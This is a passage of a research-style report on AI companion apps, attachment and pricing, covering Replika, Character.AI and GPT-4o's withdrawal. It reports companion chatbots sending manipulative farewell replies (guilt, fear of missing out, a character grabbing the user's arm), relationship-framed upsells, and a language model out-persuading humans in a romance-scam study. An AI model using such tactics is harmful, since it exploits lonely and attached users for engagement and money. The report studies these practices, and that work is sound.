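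Most software companies design their plans to sell the most desirable features to the keenest customers. A price list can't show whether attached users pay more for memory or romance than other people who find those features equally useful.

The prices are modest. In Canada, Ultra costs C$15 to C$52 a year more than the plans labeled simply "annual" or "yearly", or about C$1 to C$4 a month. This is much less than the $15 a month that separated attached from unattached users in the earlier worked example. Gems can add to the bill. Packs cost $0.99 to $19.99 in the US store, and users can buy them as often as they like.

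There is also no clear sign that Luka has raised Replika's list prices, which theory predicts a provider will do once users are locked in. An undated copy of the App Store's *Replika* page, from when the app still ran on iOS 15, lists the same monthly and annual subscription prices in dollars that App Pricing Lab recorded in March 2026. The page doesn't name the country, so this is only weak evidence that prices have held steady. Luka could also have earned more per subscriber without changing its list prices, by moving people to more expensive plans or ending discounts.

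A reported price cut at Character.AI is probably an error. Costbench's *Character.ai Pricing Change* (2026) describes a 91.7% cut in August 2026, from $119.88 to $9.99 a month. But $119.88 is exactly twelve times $9.99, so Costbench seems to have mistaken a yearly price for a monthly one.

Some smaller apps charge by the week. The App Store listing for *Romantic AI Girlfriend Chat* includes a weekly subscription at $6.99 and an annual one at $44.99. Someone who expects to lose interest quickly might sensibly choose the weekly plan, but if she becomes attached and keeps it for a year, she will pay about $363, eight times the annual price. The listing for *AI Chat Girlfriend* has a similar gap, with a weekly plan at $6.99 and a yearly one at $59.99. Attached users can avoid the higher rate by switching plans, so this pricing works best on people who don't notice how long they have subscribed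 or don't want to admit that they will stay.

The terms of service for Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky all stated that changes to the terms would apply immediately and without notice. Rauh and colleagues treat this as a consumer protection problem. It also makes hold-up possible, since a provider could raise the price after a user has become attached.

### No evidence of personalized prices

Neither audit found an app that set prices or discounts according to how attached a user seemed, but the audits were unlikely to detect such pricing. A single researcher used each app under a new identity, so the team could not compare offers made to different customers.

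The store listings contain several prices for what look like similar plans. In the Japanese App Store's *Replika* listing, annual plans range from ¥4,300 for a "special offer" to ¥9,990, excluding the more expensive Ultra, Max and Platinum plans. Apple lists the plans together without saying who receives which one. The differences could reflect promotions, different features or older plans that some subscribers still have. They show that Replika's developer, Luka, charges different prices, but not that it bases each user's price on their conversations.

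A better test would use pairs of new accounts with the same age, location, device and amount of use. In each pair, one user would tell the companion that she loved it and the other would chat about films and recipes. If the affectionate users consistently received fewer discounts over several weeks, this would be good evidence that the provider was basing prices on attachment. PolyBuzz's discounts for linking a credit card aren't good evidence of this, because any user could link one.

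### The Center for Democracy & Technology's taxonomy

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) is a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit. Joshi and her colleagues started with dark patterns that researchers had described in other technologies, whereas the audits started with apps. They kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. The report lists 37 patterns and covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

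The list has five categories. Three cover data collection, misleading information and designs that keep people using a chatbot longer than they intended. The other two, "False Social and Emotional Connection" and "Incentivized and Coercive Monetization", relate most directly to attachment and money. Because the list came from earlier research, it includes some patterns that nobody has yet found in a chatbot.

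The emotional category begins with ways of creating a bond. A companion may have an appealing face, agree with everything the user believes, or engage in what Joshi and colleagues call "playacting", such as claiming to have watched a film and giving an opinion of it. They accept that many users enjoy this and don't consider all of it harmful in itself, but they worry that it can make people more vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation.

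Other patterns in the category use an existing bond. A chatbot might make a user feel guilty for leaving, learn which emotional appeals work on her and repeat them, or show her an ad when she is feeling low. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies targeting vulnerable moments this way, although a system trained to maximize engagement might learn to do it.

They found more examples of the monetization patterns, several in Replika. They class a banner that repeatedly invited users to "Unlock Replika Pro" as pressured selling. An ad claimed that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", while smaller text gave the total number of people who had joined as 10 million. If "millions" means at least two million, the claim would require at least one in five of those people to have met a soulmate.

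A complaint that the Tech Justice Law Project filed about Replika describes a user who received blurred "romantic selfies" from the companion and then learned that opening them required a subscription. The character replied, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". Joshi and colleagues classify this as bait and switch. An online florist could use that tactic too, but couldn't present the upgrade as a step that customers might take together with someone they love.

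Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies stop using the language of a relationship to promote upgrades, because an emotional connection "may artificially increase willingness to pay". They show that companies make such appeals, but don't measure whether attached users pay more in response.

The pattern closest to hold-up is "Payment to Avoid Negative Consequences", in which users pay to keep something they already have. Joshi and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed it in AI chatbots. Their hypothetical example is a company threatening to delete a companion's memories or personality unless the user upgrades.

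Their definition also covers payment for continued access to features that used to be available. On an older copy of the App Store's *Replika* page, a reviewer asked Luka to keep role-play free for everyone. Luka replied that it had "moved romantic role-play & romantic options to Pro" and that it offered free trials and promotions. This change seems to fit the definition for anyone who already had a romantic companion on the free version. These users had to pay to continue the same relationship, although Luka didn't threaten to erase the character.

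## What controlled experiments show

Rauh and colleagues' audit recorded a companion pleading with a user to stay, but an audit can't show whether the plea works. Experiments can, by randomly assigning people different replies and comparing what they do next. Researchers have studied the effects on time spent chatting most thoroughly, those on disclosure and compliance less so, and those on spending hardly at all.

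### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, describes studies with colleagues on how companion apps reply when users say goodbye and whether those replies keep them talking. The team first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot at all, since they can just close the app. On three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye, and they were more likely to after a long conversation. A manipulative reply to a goodbye can therefore reach only a minority of users, but probably the more involved ones.

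For the audit, the team collected 200 farewell replies from each of six apps. They sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", after only four exchanges, and two coders classified each reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%.

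These rates partly depend on which characters the team sampled. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team chose at random from popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may well plead with any user who leaves.

The second study tested whether the replies keep people chatting. The team had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Five used tactics from the audit, and one neutral reply wished the participant a calm and peaceful day. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know that the team would pay them for the extra time, so they had no financial reason to stay.

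The table also includes results from the fourth study, in which different people rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent such a reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds in the chat afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
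| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Another 3% ignored the goodbye.)

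All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The widely quoted result that manipulative farewells raise engagement "up to 14x" refers only to the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, the most effective of the five. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after that reply, almost 16 times the 0.23 they sent after the neutral one. The figure of 14 is roughly the increase divided by the starting level, and it is so high because people sent almost nothing after the neutral reply. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, and the number of words sevenfold. The fear-of-missing-out reply added about three messages and 82 seconds.

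The extra 82 seconds per goodbye are worth very little money. Ark Invest's estimates imply that companion apps with advertising earn 15 cents per hour of use. At that rate, 82 seconds would bring in a third of a cent, and a user who was tricked into staying every day for a year would bring in about $1.25. A provider with millions of users might still want the money. The extra time could also help to form a habit, but the experiment didn't measure that.

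### Why people stayed

Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. The team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step, such as an emotion. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on all three measures. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people replied quickly and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the random assignment because participants reported their feelings only after the chat ended.

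The conversations fit this account. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative farewell. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Another answered the plea not to leave with "you're going to stop existing lol". Among these participants, everyone in the fear-of-missing-out group showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say.

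Most people would ask the same question if a stranger said "one more thing", and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can have real power over users' behavior through ordinary conversational habits, without any emotional attachment.

In the third study, another 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received either the neutral or the fear-of-missing-out reply. The type of reply explained 17% of the variation in how long people stayed and 27% of the variation in how many messages they sent. The length of the earlier chat explained less than 1% of either, and the manipulative reply worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. Again, people who received it were more curious but didn't enjoy themselves more. We can't infer much from a ten-minute difference about someone who has talked to the same character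 for two years.

### What manipulation costs the provider

In the fourth study, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated the company behind it. The two most forceful replies drew the worst ratings. On a 100-point scale, intent to quit was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 when the character grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it said it needed her. In the same order, willingness to criticize the app to others was 35, 67 and 62, and agreement that the company deserved to be sued was 17, 37 and 31. The fear-of-missing-out reply didn't significantly worsen any of these ratings.

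The reply that kept people longest also did the company the least harm. De Freitas, quoted in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), says people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation that uses fear of missing out. But participants in the fourth study rated this reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. People may notice the manipulation less easily in their own conversations than in someone else's, or they may notice it and not much mind. The April 2026 summary of the research adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. If so, the tactic may become less effective once users learn to recognize it.

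The results also suggest that in 2025 providers weren't carefully optimizing their apps' replies to goodbyes. A provider that tested these replies for engagement would soon discover the "one more thing" tactic, yet it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, or about 6% of all replies from the five apps. Emotional neglect was more common, although it kept people for the shortest time and angered them more than most other tactics did. The replies look more like a language model imitating needy characters in fiction, though providers are still responsible for what their apps write.

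These ratings came from people who were imagining an app they didn't use. Someone who loves her companion might forgive a clingy reply or even welcome it as a sign of affection. She might also be more hurt than a stranger would be if she decided the company had scripted it.

### Comfort and care as separate routes

De Freitas treats attachment (the need for comfort) and caregiving (the urge to give care) as separate psychological systems, either of which can keep someone using a companion app. People also get attached to celebrities and objects, but these don't ask an individual fan or owner for help. A companion can offer comfort and ask for help, so an app could keep a user who no longer gets much comfort from it by making her feel responsible for the character.

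De Freitas derives two untested predictions from this. First, if experimenters strengthen people's attachment to a companion, its displays of distress should keep them in the chat longer, because they have more at stake. Second, when people withdraw from human company as they use a companion more, feelings of responsibility and guilt toward it should help explain the withdrawal, even after researchers account for attachment. The usual explanations are that the chatbot satisfies their need for company or lets them avoid unpredictable people. On De Freitas's account, users would also be spending their limited capacity for care on the character. De Freitas suspects that adolescents and older people who have lost family or pets are especially vulnerable.

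The farewell experiments give the caregiving idea little support so far. "Please don't leave, I need you!" was the plainest request for care among the five replies, but it gained the least extra time, and guilt explained none of its effect. These results don't refute the idea, because the first prediction implies that such a plea should be weak among strangers and strong among attached users. The study that varied the length of acquaintance can't test this prediction either, because it used only the fear-of-missing-out reply.

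The distinction affects what a provider could sell. Users who want comfort have reason to pay for better conversation or longer memory, and a rival could compete by offering more of either. Users who feel responsible for a character may buy it gifts or keep paying so as not to abandon it, and a better chatbot elsewhere wouldn't make them feel less responsible. In the earlier example, caregiving would add mostly to the $60 cost of leaving and very little to the $20 value of the service.

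### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Testing De Freitas's first prediction would require a way to strengthen attachment on purpose. Kirk and colleagues showed in their month-long trial that this is possible, at least to a modest degree. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They used five settings, from cold and formal to very warm.

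Nearly 2,000 UK adults talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Because all the versions came from the same model and were about equally coherent, differences between the groups should reflect warmth rather than general quality.

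People who used the warm versions reported 6 points more separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) on a 100-point scale than people who used the cold ones. They also felt better understood, by 10 points, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. When people had only a single session, warmth had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

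Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest, perhaps because people find a chatbot off-putting when it claims too human a life. So a company can't keep making it harder for users to leave just by making its character more affectionate. But commercial models may already be near the level that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the moderately warm one.

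Wanting and liking diverged somewhat. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if attachment makes leaving harder, since the difficulty might hardly show until leaving became a real prospect.

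The evidence about individuals is weaker. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political ones with a cold version. But they classified people only by whether each rating rose or fell, so someone whose sadness rose by one point counted the same as someone who had become miserable. "Dependency" seems too strong a word for many of these cases.

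The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. The odds were about twice as high as in a parallel study in which people had talked with the AI only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. Warmth made less difference than one would expect from the questionnaires. The moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, so the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly overall. Some participants may have said goodbye just to be polite.

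People gave up only a few minutes of unpaid time, but they did so for an AI that the researchers had assigned to them a month earlier. People who choose their own companion, name it and talk to it for years would presumably give up more, though how much more is unknown.

### Loneliness and the value of the service

People may also pay for companions because companions help them. The clearest benefit in experiments is short-term relief from loneliness. De Freitas describes experiments he ran with colleagues in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. The companion also relieved loneliness over a week of daily use, but the benefit didn't build up across sessions.

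Other trials had more mixed results. In one that De Freitas cites, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned fellow participant. However, the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being and felt more connected to their university than those who didn't. The comparison group had no app, so some of the gain could have come from having any new daily activity.

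Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions put people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, but this advantage faded over the month and left no measurable difference in emotional or social health. People who talked about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. These results compare versions and uses of the same chatbot, so they don't show that using a chatbot is worse than not using one. They do suggest that warmth, the feature that most increased attachment, added little to the lasting value of the service.

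If a companion brings relief that lasts an evening, a lonely person has good reason to return the next day and keep subscribing, just as people keep buying painkillers. Her payments would look the same in the company's accounts whether she stayed for the relief or because quitting would hurt. But if the relief comes mainly from feeling heard, many chatbots could provide it, and a user who wanted only that could leave when the price went up. Relief can therefore explain why people pay for a companion better than it can explain why someone would pay extra for one particular character.

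### Disclosure and compliance

Kirk and colleagues' trial offers the most direct evidence on whether warmth makes people disclose more. Participants who used the warm versions were 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who used the cold versions. The average across all groups was 68 out of 100, much higher than for any other sign of attachment. Topic mattered more than warmth. People assigned to emotional conversations were 6.7 points more comfortable disclosing than those assigned to politics, and the gap more than doubled over the month. A provider that wanted personal data might therefore gain more by steering conversations toward feelings than by making the character more affectionate. However, participants rated their comfort with sharing, so the result doesn't show how much they revealed.

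In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind counted what people actually revealed. Over five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For a third of them, the chatbot had a record of earlier sessions. For another third, it drew on a long survey they had filled in beforehand, and for the rest it had no information about them.

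Closeness and disclosure rose over the five days, whichever chatbot people used. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, from a base of roughly 4. The number of personal details in each conversation rose by about 0.16 a session without memory and 0.25 with it. By the end, participants were also more likely to agree that sharing intimate information with AI is acceptable. This view shifted more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from AI.

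The experiment can't show whether people disclosed more because they felt closer, since it varied what the chatbot knew and not how close people felt. Disclosure might have created the closeness, or both might have grown as people got used to the task. Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer than the plain chatbot did, so memory may have raised disclosure a little without strengthening the bond. People with the memory chatbot averaged 3.3 personal details per session, against 3.0 for those with the plain one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

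Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on attachment, which is somewhat surprising given that the industry charges for it. One explanation is that a few days or weeks of shared history aren't worth much, and that memory starts to matter when users have years of history to lose. Another is that people overrate memory when they choose a subscription. In the trial, participants whose AI had no memory feature thought that the warm versions remembered them better than the cold ones did.

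Researchers have studied compliance less. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) investigated romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build emotional trust over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. In the experiment, 22 people exchanged messages for a week with a person and a language model, believing both were human. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human.

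If each partner made one request of each of the 22 participants, those rates would amount to about ten people against four. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a bond, because both partners were trying to win trust. A fair test would compare a friendly model with an equally competent but distant one. Companion users also know they are talking to software, which could make them warier of its requests. The result does show that a language model can build enough trust in a week to get some people to do what it asks.

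Akbulut and colleagues tested something closer to blind trust by asking participants, after the fifth session, to judge an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People whose chatbot had been personalized to them accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. They also felt no closer to the chatbot, so the result doesn't show what effect real attachment would have.

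### Spending

Several experiments have tested whether AI can persuade people to give away real money, but the participants had no bond with the AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with an AI that argued for a petition and could then give part of a bonus to the organization behind it. They gave 8 pence more than a control group, or 12 pence more when the bonus was between £2 and £4. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI raised more than professional canvassers when each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect.

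A chatbot can thus persuade strangers to part with small sums of money in one conversation. This makes it more plausible that a companion could do the same with a user who is attached to it. But to show that the attachment itself gives the provider leverage, an experiment would have to find that the companion gets more money than an equally persuasive chatbot to which the user has no attachment.

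The closest experiment on subscription prices used hypothetical money. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries chatted with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They then stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each, up to $10. They bid $0.43 a week (just under $2 a month) more for a model trained on their own past preferences than for the standard version. Training on people's preferences had also made the model more relationship-seeking.

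The $0.43 reflects more than warmth, because the training also made the model more flattering, more specific and wordier, and people rewarded all of these traits. When the researchers separated the traits statistically, a one-point increase in specificity raised a conversation's rating by 4.9 points out of 100, compared with 2.3 for flattery and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Training had raised relationship-seeking by only about 0.6 points, so warmth would account for less than one point of the model's nearly six-point advantage in ratings. People seem to have mainly wanted concrete answers. They had also talked to each model for only a few minutes, which is hardly long enough to become attached to it.

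None of these experiments tested whether people spend more on a companion once they are attached to it. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial may come closest. Each week, participants also discussed with their AI whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the team is reserving those results for a separate paper. Because the trial assigned warmth at random and used real money, the results could show whether a chatbot that people are sadder to leave is also better at getting them to donate, though donating to charity is different from paying the company that owns the character.

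A direct test of pricing power would need participants who are already attached to a companion and are spending real money. Researchers could give people a warm or a cold companion for several months, then let them choose between keeping it at a higher price and switching to an equally capable new one at a lower price. The premium people paid to keep the old companion would measure their switching cost in dollars. If the premium was larger in the warm group, attachment would be the likely reason.

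## What happened when providers changed or withdrew companions

Nobody has published such a test, but several providers have changed or withdrawn companions that people were already attached to. These events are rough natural experiments with real bonds and subscriptions, and outsiders can partly see who protests, pays or leaves. But a provider usually changes a companion for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group, and only the provider knows who canceled. None of the events was a simple price increase either, so they are better evidence of what a provider can do to attached users than of what it can charge them.

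### Replika without erotic roleplay

Until February 2023, Luka sold romantic and sexual conversation as part of Replika's paid tier. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports that users paid $69.99 a year to make their Replika a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. According to Vice, Luka's ads offered "spicy selfies" and implied that lonely people could pay for sexual fulfillment. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company embraced sexual roleplay once it realized this could increase subscriptions. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied luring users with promises of sex and said the company had never promised adult content.

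In early February, companions began to deflect sexual advances with lines such as "let's change the subject". Travis Butterworth had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and considered himself married to her. He told Tong that Lily Rose had become "a shell of her former self". Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines. Luka didn't explain the change publicly at first, so users had to guess whether it was permanent.

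The reason for the change is still disputed. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a response to a recent order from Italy's data protection authority that Luka stop processing Italians' data. Kuyda told Tong that the change had nothing to do with Italy or investors, and that the company needed to set safety standards.

Luka had made the product worse for many subscribers without lowering the price. A company can exploit locked-in customers this way when the change cuts its costs, but Luka had given up something people were paying for, so any gain probably came from elsewhere. Tong notes that many venture capital firms avoid pornography, and that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content from its app. (Character.AI said it had never supported such content.) A provider can thus have good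 business reasons to change a companion that are unrelated to getting more money from the people attached to it.

Unhappy subscribers could stop paying, but many had paid in advance. Annual subscribers had no payment to withhold until their renewal date. Luka also sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99, and De Freitas and colleagues found that lifetime subscribers felt closer to their Replikas than people on shorter plans. Some of the most attached users therefore had no future payments to withhold. Vice reported that some people got refunds, while the blogger giovanh (2023) complained that Luka gave none automatically and that each customer had to dispute the charge with Apple.

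On March 24, seven weeks after the change, Luka partly reversed it by letting anyone who had signed up before February 1 switch back to the old version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", according to the news report *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Motherboard reported that Luka planned a separate romance app for newer users, and by July the company had launched one called Blush. Old customers thus kept a feature that new ones couldn't buy, whereas in the standard switching-cost models new customers get the bargain and old ones pay for it later.

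Few people seem to have used the option at first. The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. That was early, and many eligible users may have already stopped using the app. A small percentage of all users could also be a large share of paying customers. Replika had 2 million users and 250,000 subscribers at the time, so 3% of all users would be 60,000 people, equal to almost a quarter of the number of subscribers.

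The company survived the dispute and by July 2023 reported 500,000 subscribers, according to Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*. That is apparently double the count from four months earlier, but both figures come from the company and date from after the change, so they don't show that the attached users stayed. Many people might have canceled in February, before the first count, and newcomers could have replaced them. To find out, we would need to compare monthly cancellations by people who had a romantic Replika with those by people who didn't.

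There is also little sign that Luka used the episode to charge more. The $69.99 annual price was still available in March 2026, and the monthly price had fallen from the $19.99 that De Freitas and colleagues report to $14.99 or less.

### When a companion no longer seems the same

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", the sense that a companion is no longer the same being. They measured the reaction by comparing posts written before and after February 3, 2023, on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Their sample contained 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from January and February of that year.

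| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts containing mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by 4 points after Luka introduced an unrelated feature in June 2023. So neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the anger.

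The team used software to classify emotions, then read 100 of the posts it had labeled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, so the software had overcounted it. Still, 40 linked their sadness to losing their Replika altogether, which resembles a bereavement. Joyful posts also increased, partly because people were joking about the filters or sharing ways around them. Users could therefore try to get around the filters, as well as complain or leave.

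Posts about refunds outnumbered those with mental health terms by five to one. This partly reflects the method, since nearly everyone who wants a refund uses that word, while people describe distress in many ways. Even so, hundreds of posts were about getting money back, which suggests the bond had not made users willing to accept whatever terms the provider set. Some of these customers may have wanted explicit conversation more than a particular character. The posts also stop at the end of February, nearly a month before the reversal, so they can't show who left for good.

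To test identity discontinuity, the team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold and unwilling to spend time with them or left it the same. Expected mourning was 51 on a 100-point scale after the cold update, compared with 8 when the companion stayed the same. If the company let users restore the original companion, mourning after the cold update fell to 39. That was still far above the level with no change, perhaps because users had learned that the company could do it again. When nothing had changed, offering to restore the original raised mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

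Even a technical improvement can cause some of this distress. In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their companion had become more capable. Those whose companion could now understand them better expected slightly more mourning than people told of no change (21 compared with 14). Expected mourning was 40 among those whose companion could now talk to thousands of users at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Both upgrade groups agreed that the app had improved technically. A provider could therefore unintentionally hurt attached users by upgrading their companions.

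All of these participants were imagining an update, and in the first experiment 77% had no subscription. In a supplementary study, the perception that the companion was no longer the same led to more mourning among people who had invested more in the app, as measured by their subscription. If that holds for real changes, paying customers have more to lose, and a provider could in principle charge them to restore the original companion. The experiments didn't include a price for restoration, but in August 2025 OpenAI brought back a withdrawn model for paying customers only.

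### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

Many people's companions in ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default model and removed most users' access to it. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock*, a study of reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

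Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had listened to "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted more time to move their work to another model and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model came back only for paying subscribers. ChatGPT Plus, the cheaper of the two plans, cost $20 a month in the US at the time.

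For existing subscribers, this restored something they were already paying for. Attached users on the free plan, however, now had to pay $20 a month to keep a companion that had been free. This resembles the pattern that Joshi and colleagues call payment to avoid negative consequences. Of these cases, it comes closest to leverage over price.

It isn't known how many people paid for that reason. Subscribers also got higher usage limits and other features, so a new subscription wouldn't prove that someone wanted GPT-4o back. Outside revenue estimates wouldn't settle this either. Wu cites an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. A similar jump in August 2025 could have come from people who wanted to try GPT-5. OpenAI could check how many free users subscribed that week and then mostly used GPT-4o, but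 it hasn't published such a figure.

OpenAI also does not seem to have planned on removing GPT-4o to sell subscriptions. It had presented GPT-5's lower rate of "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement on GPT-4o. A company that hoped to earn money from users' bond with a model would have little reason to advertise that it was weakening that bond. One member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, wrote of hoping that GPT-4o would die soon. This fits Eom and colleagues' argument that a company selling a general assistant may break bonds for unrelated reasons.

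Even after subscribers got GPT-4o back, ChatGPT could switch them to another model in the middle of a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model they had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in September 2025. Some people were therefore paying for a companion that another model might replace just when they were upset. OpenAI presented the switching as a safety measure, and it may well have protected some users, but it left subscribers with little guarantee about which character they would be talking to.

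On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be 100,000 people for every 100 million using ChatGPT on a given day. The percentage also appears to include free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The daily figure also misses most people who used the model only once or twice a week.

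After the retirement, users kept their old conversations but could continue them only with newer models, according to OpenAI's help page. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customized chatbots until April 3. Developers could still reach some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, though Wu notes that the company removed the latest version from it on February 17. Someone with technical skill could therefore still talk to an older version of GPT-4o, but perhaps not the version they were used to.

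### What the protesters wanted

Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user said that losing GPT-4o without notice was "a huge blow to business". Another wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

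*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the movement as grief caused by attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Lai's numbers only partly support this, since some people had lost a tool they used to earn a living. These users matter for judging providers' leverage because a company that had built its work around GPT-4o would also find it hard to leave, even if no one there was emotionally attached to it.

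Many protesters objected to the lack of choice. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel", one wrote. Of the posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also mentioned rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such words, so the difference is suggestive at best. Expressions of grief and betrayal didn't show a similar increase with coercive wording. Wu's much larger collection, 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, covers a wider range of complaints. People discussed changes in how the model behaved while it was still available and whether its successors were adequate replacements.

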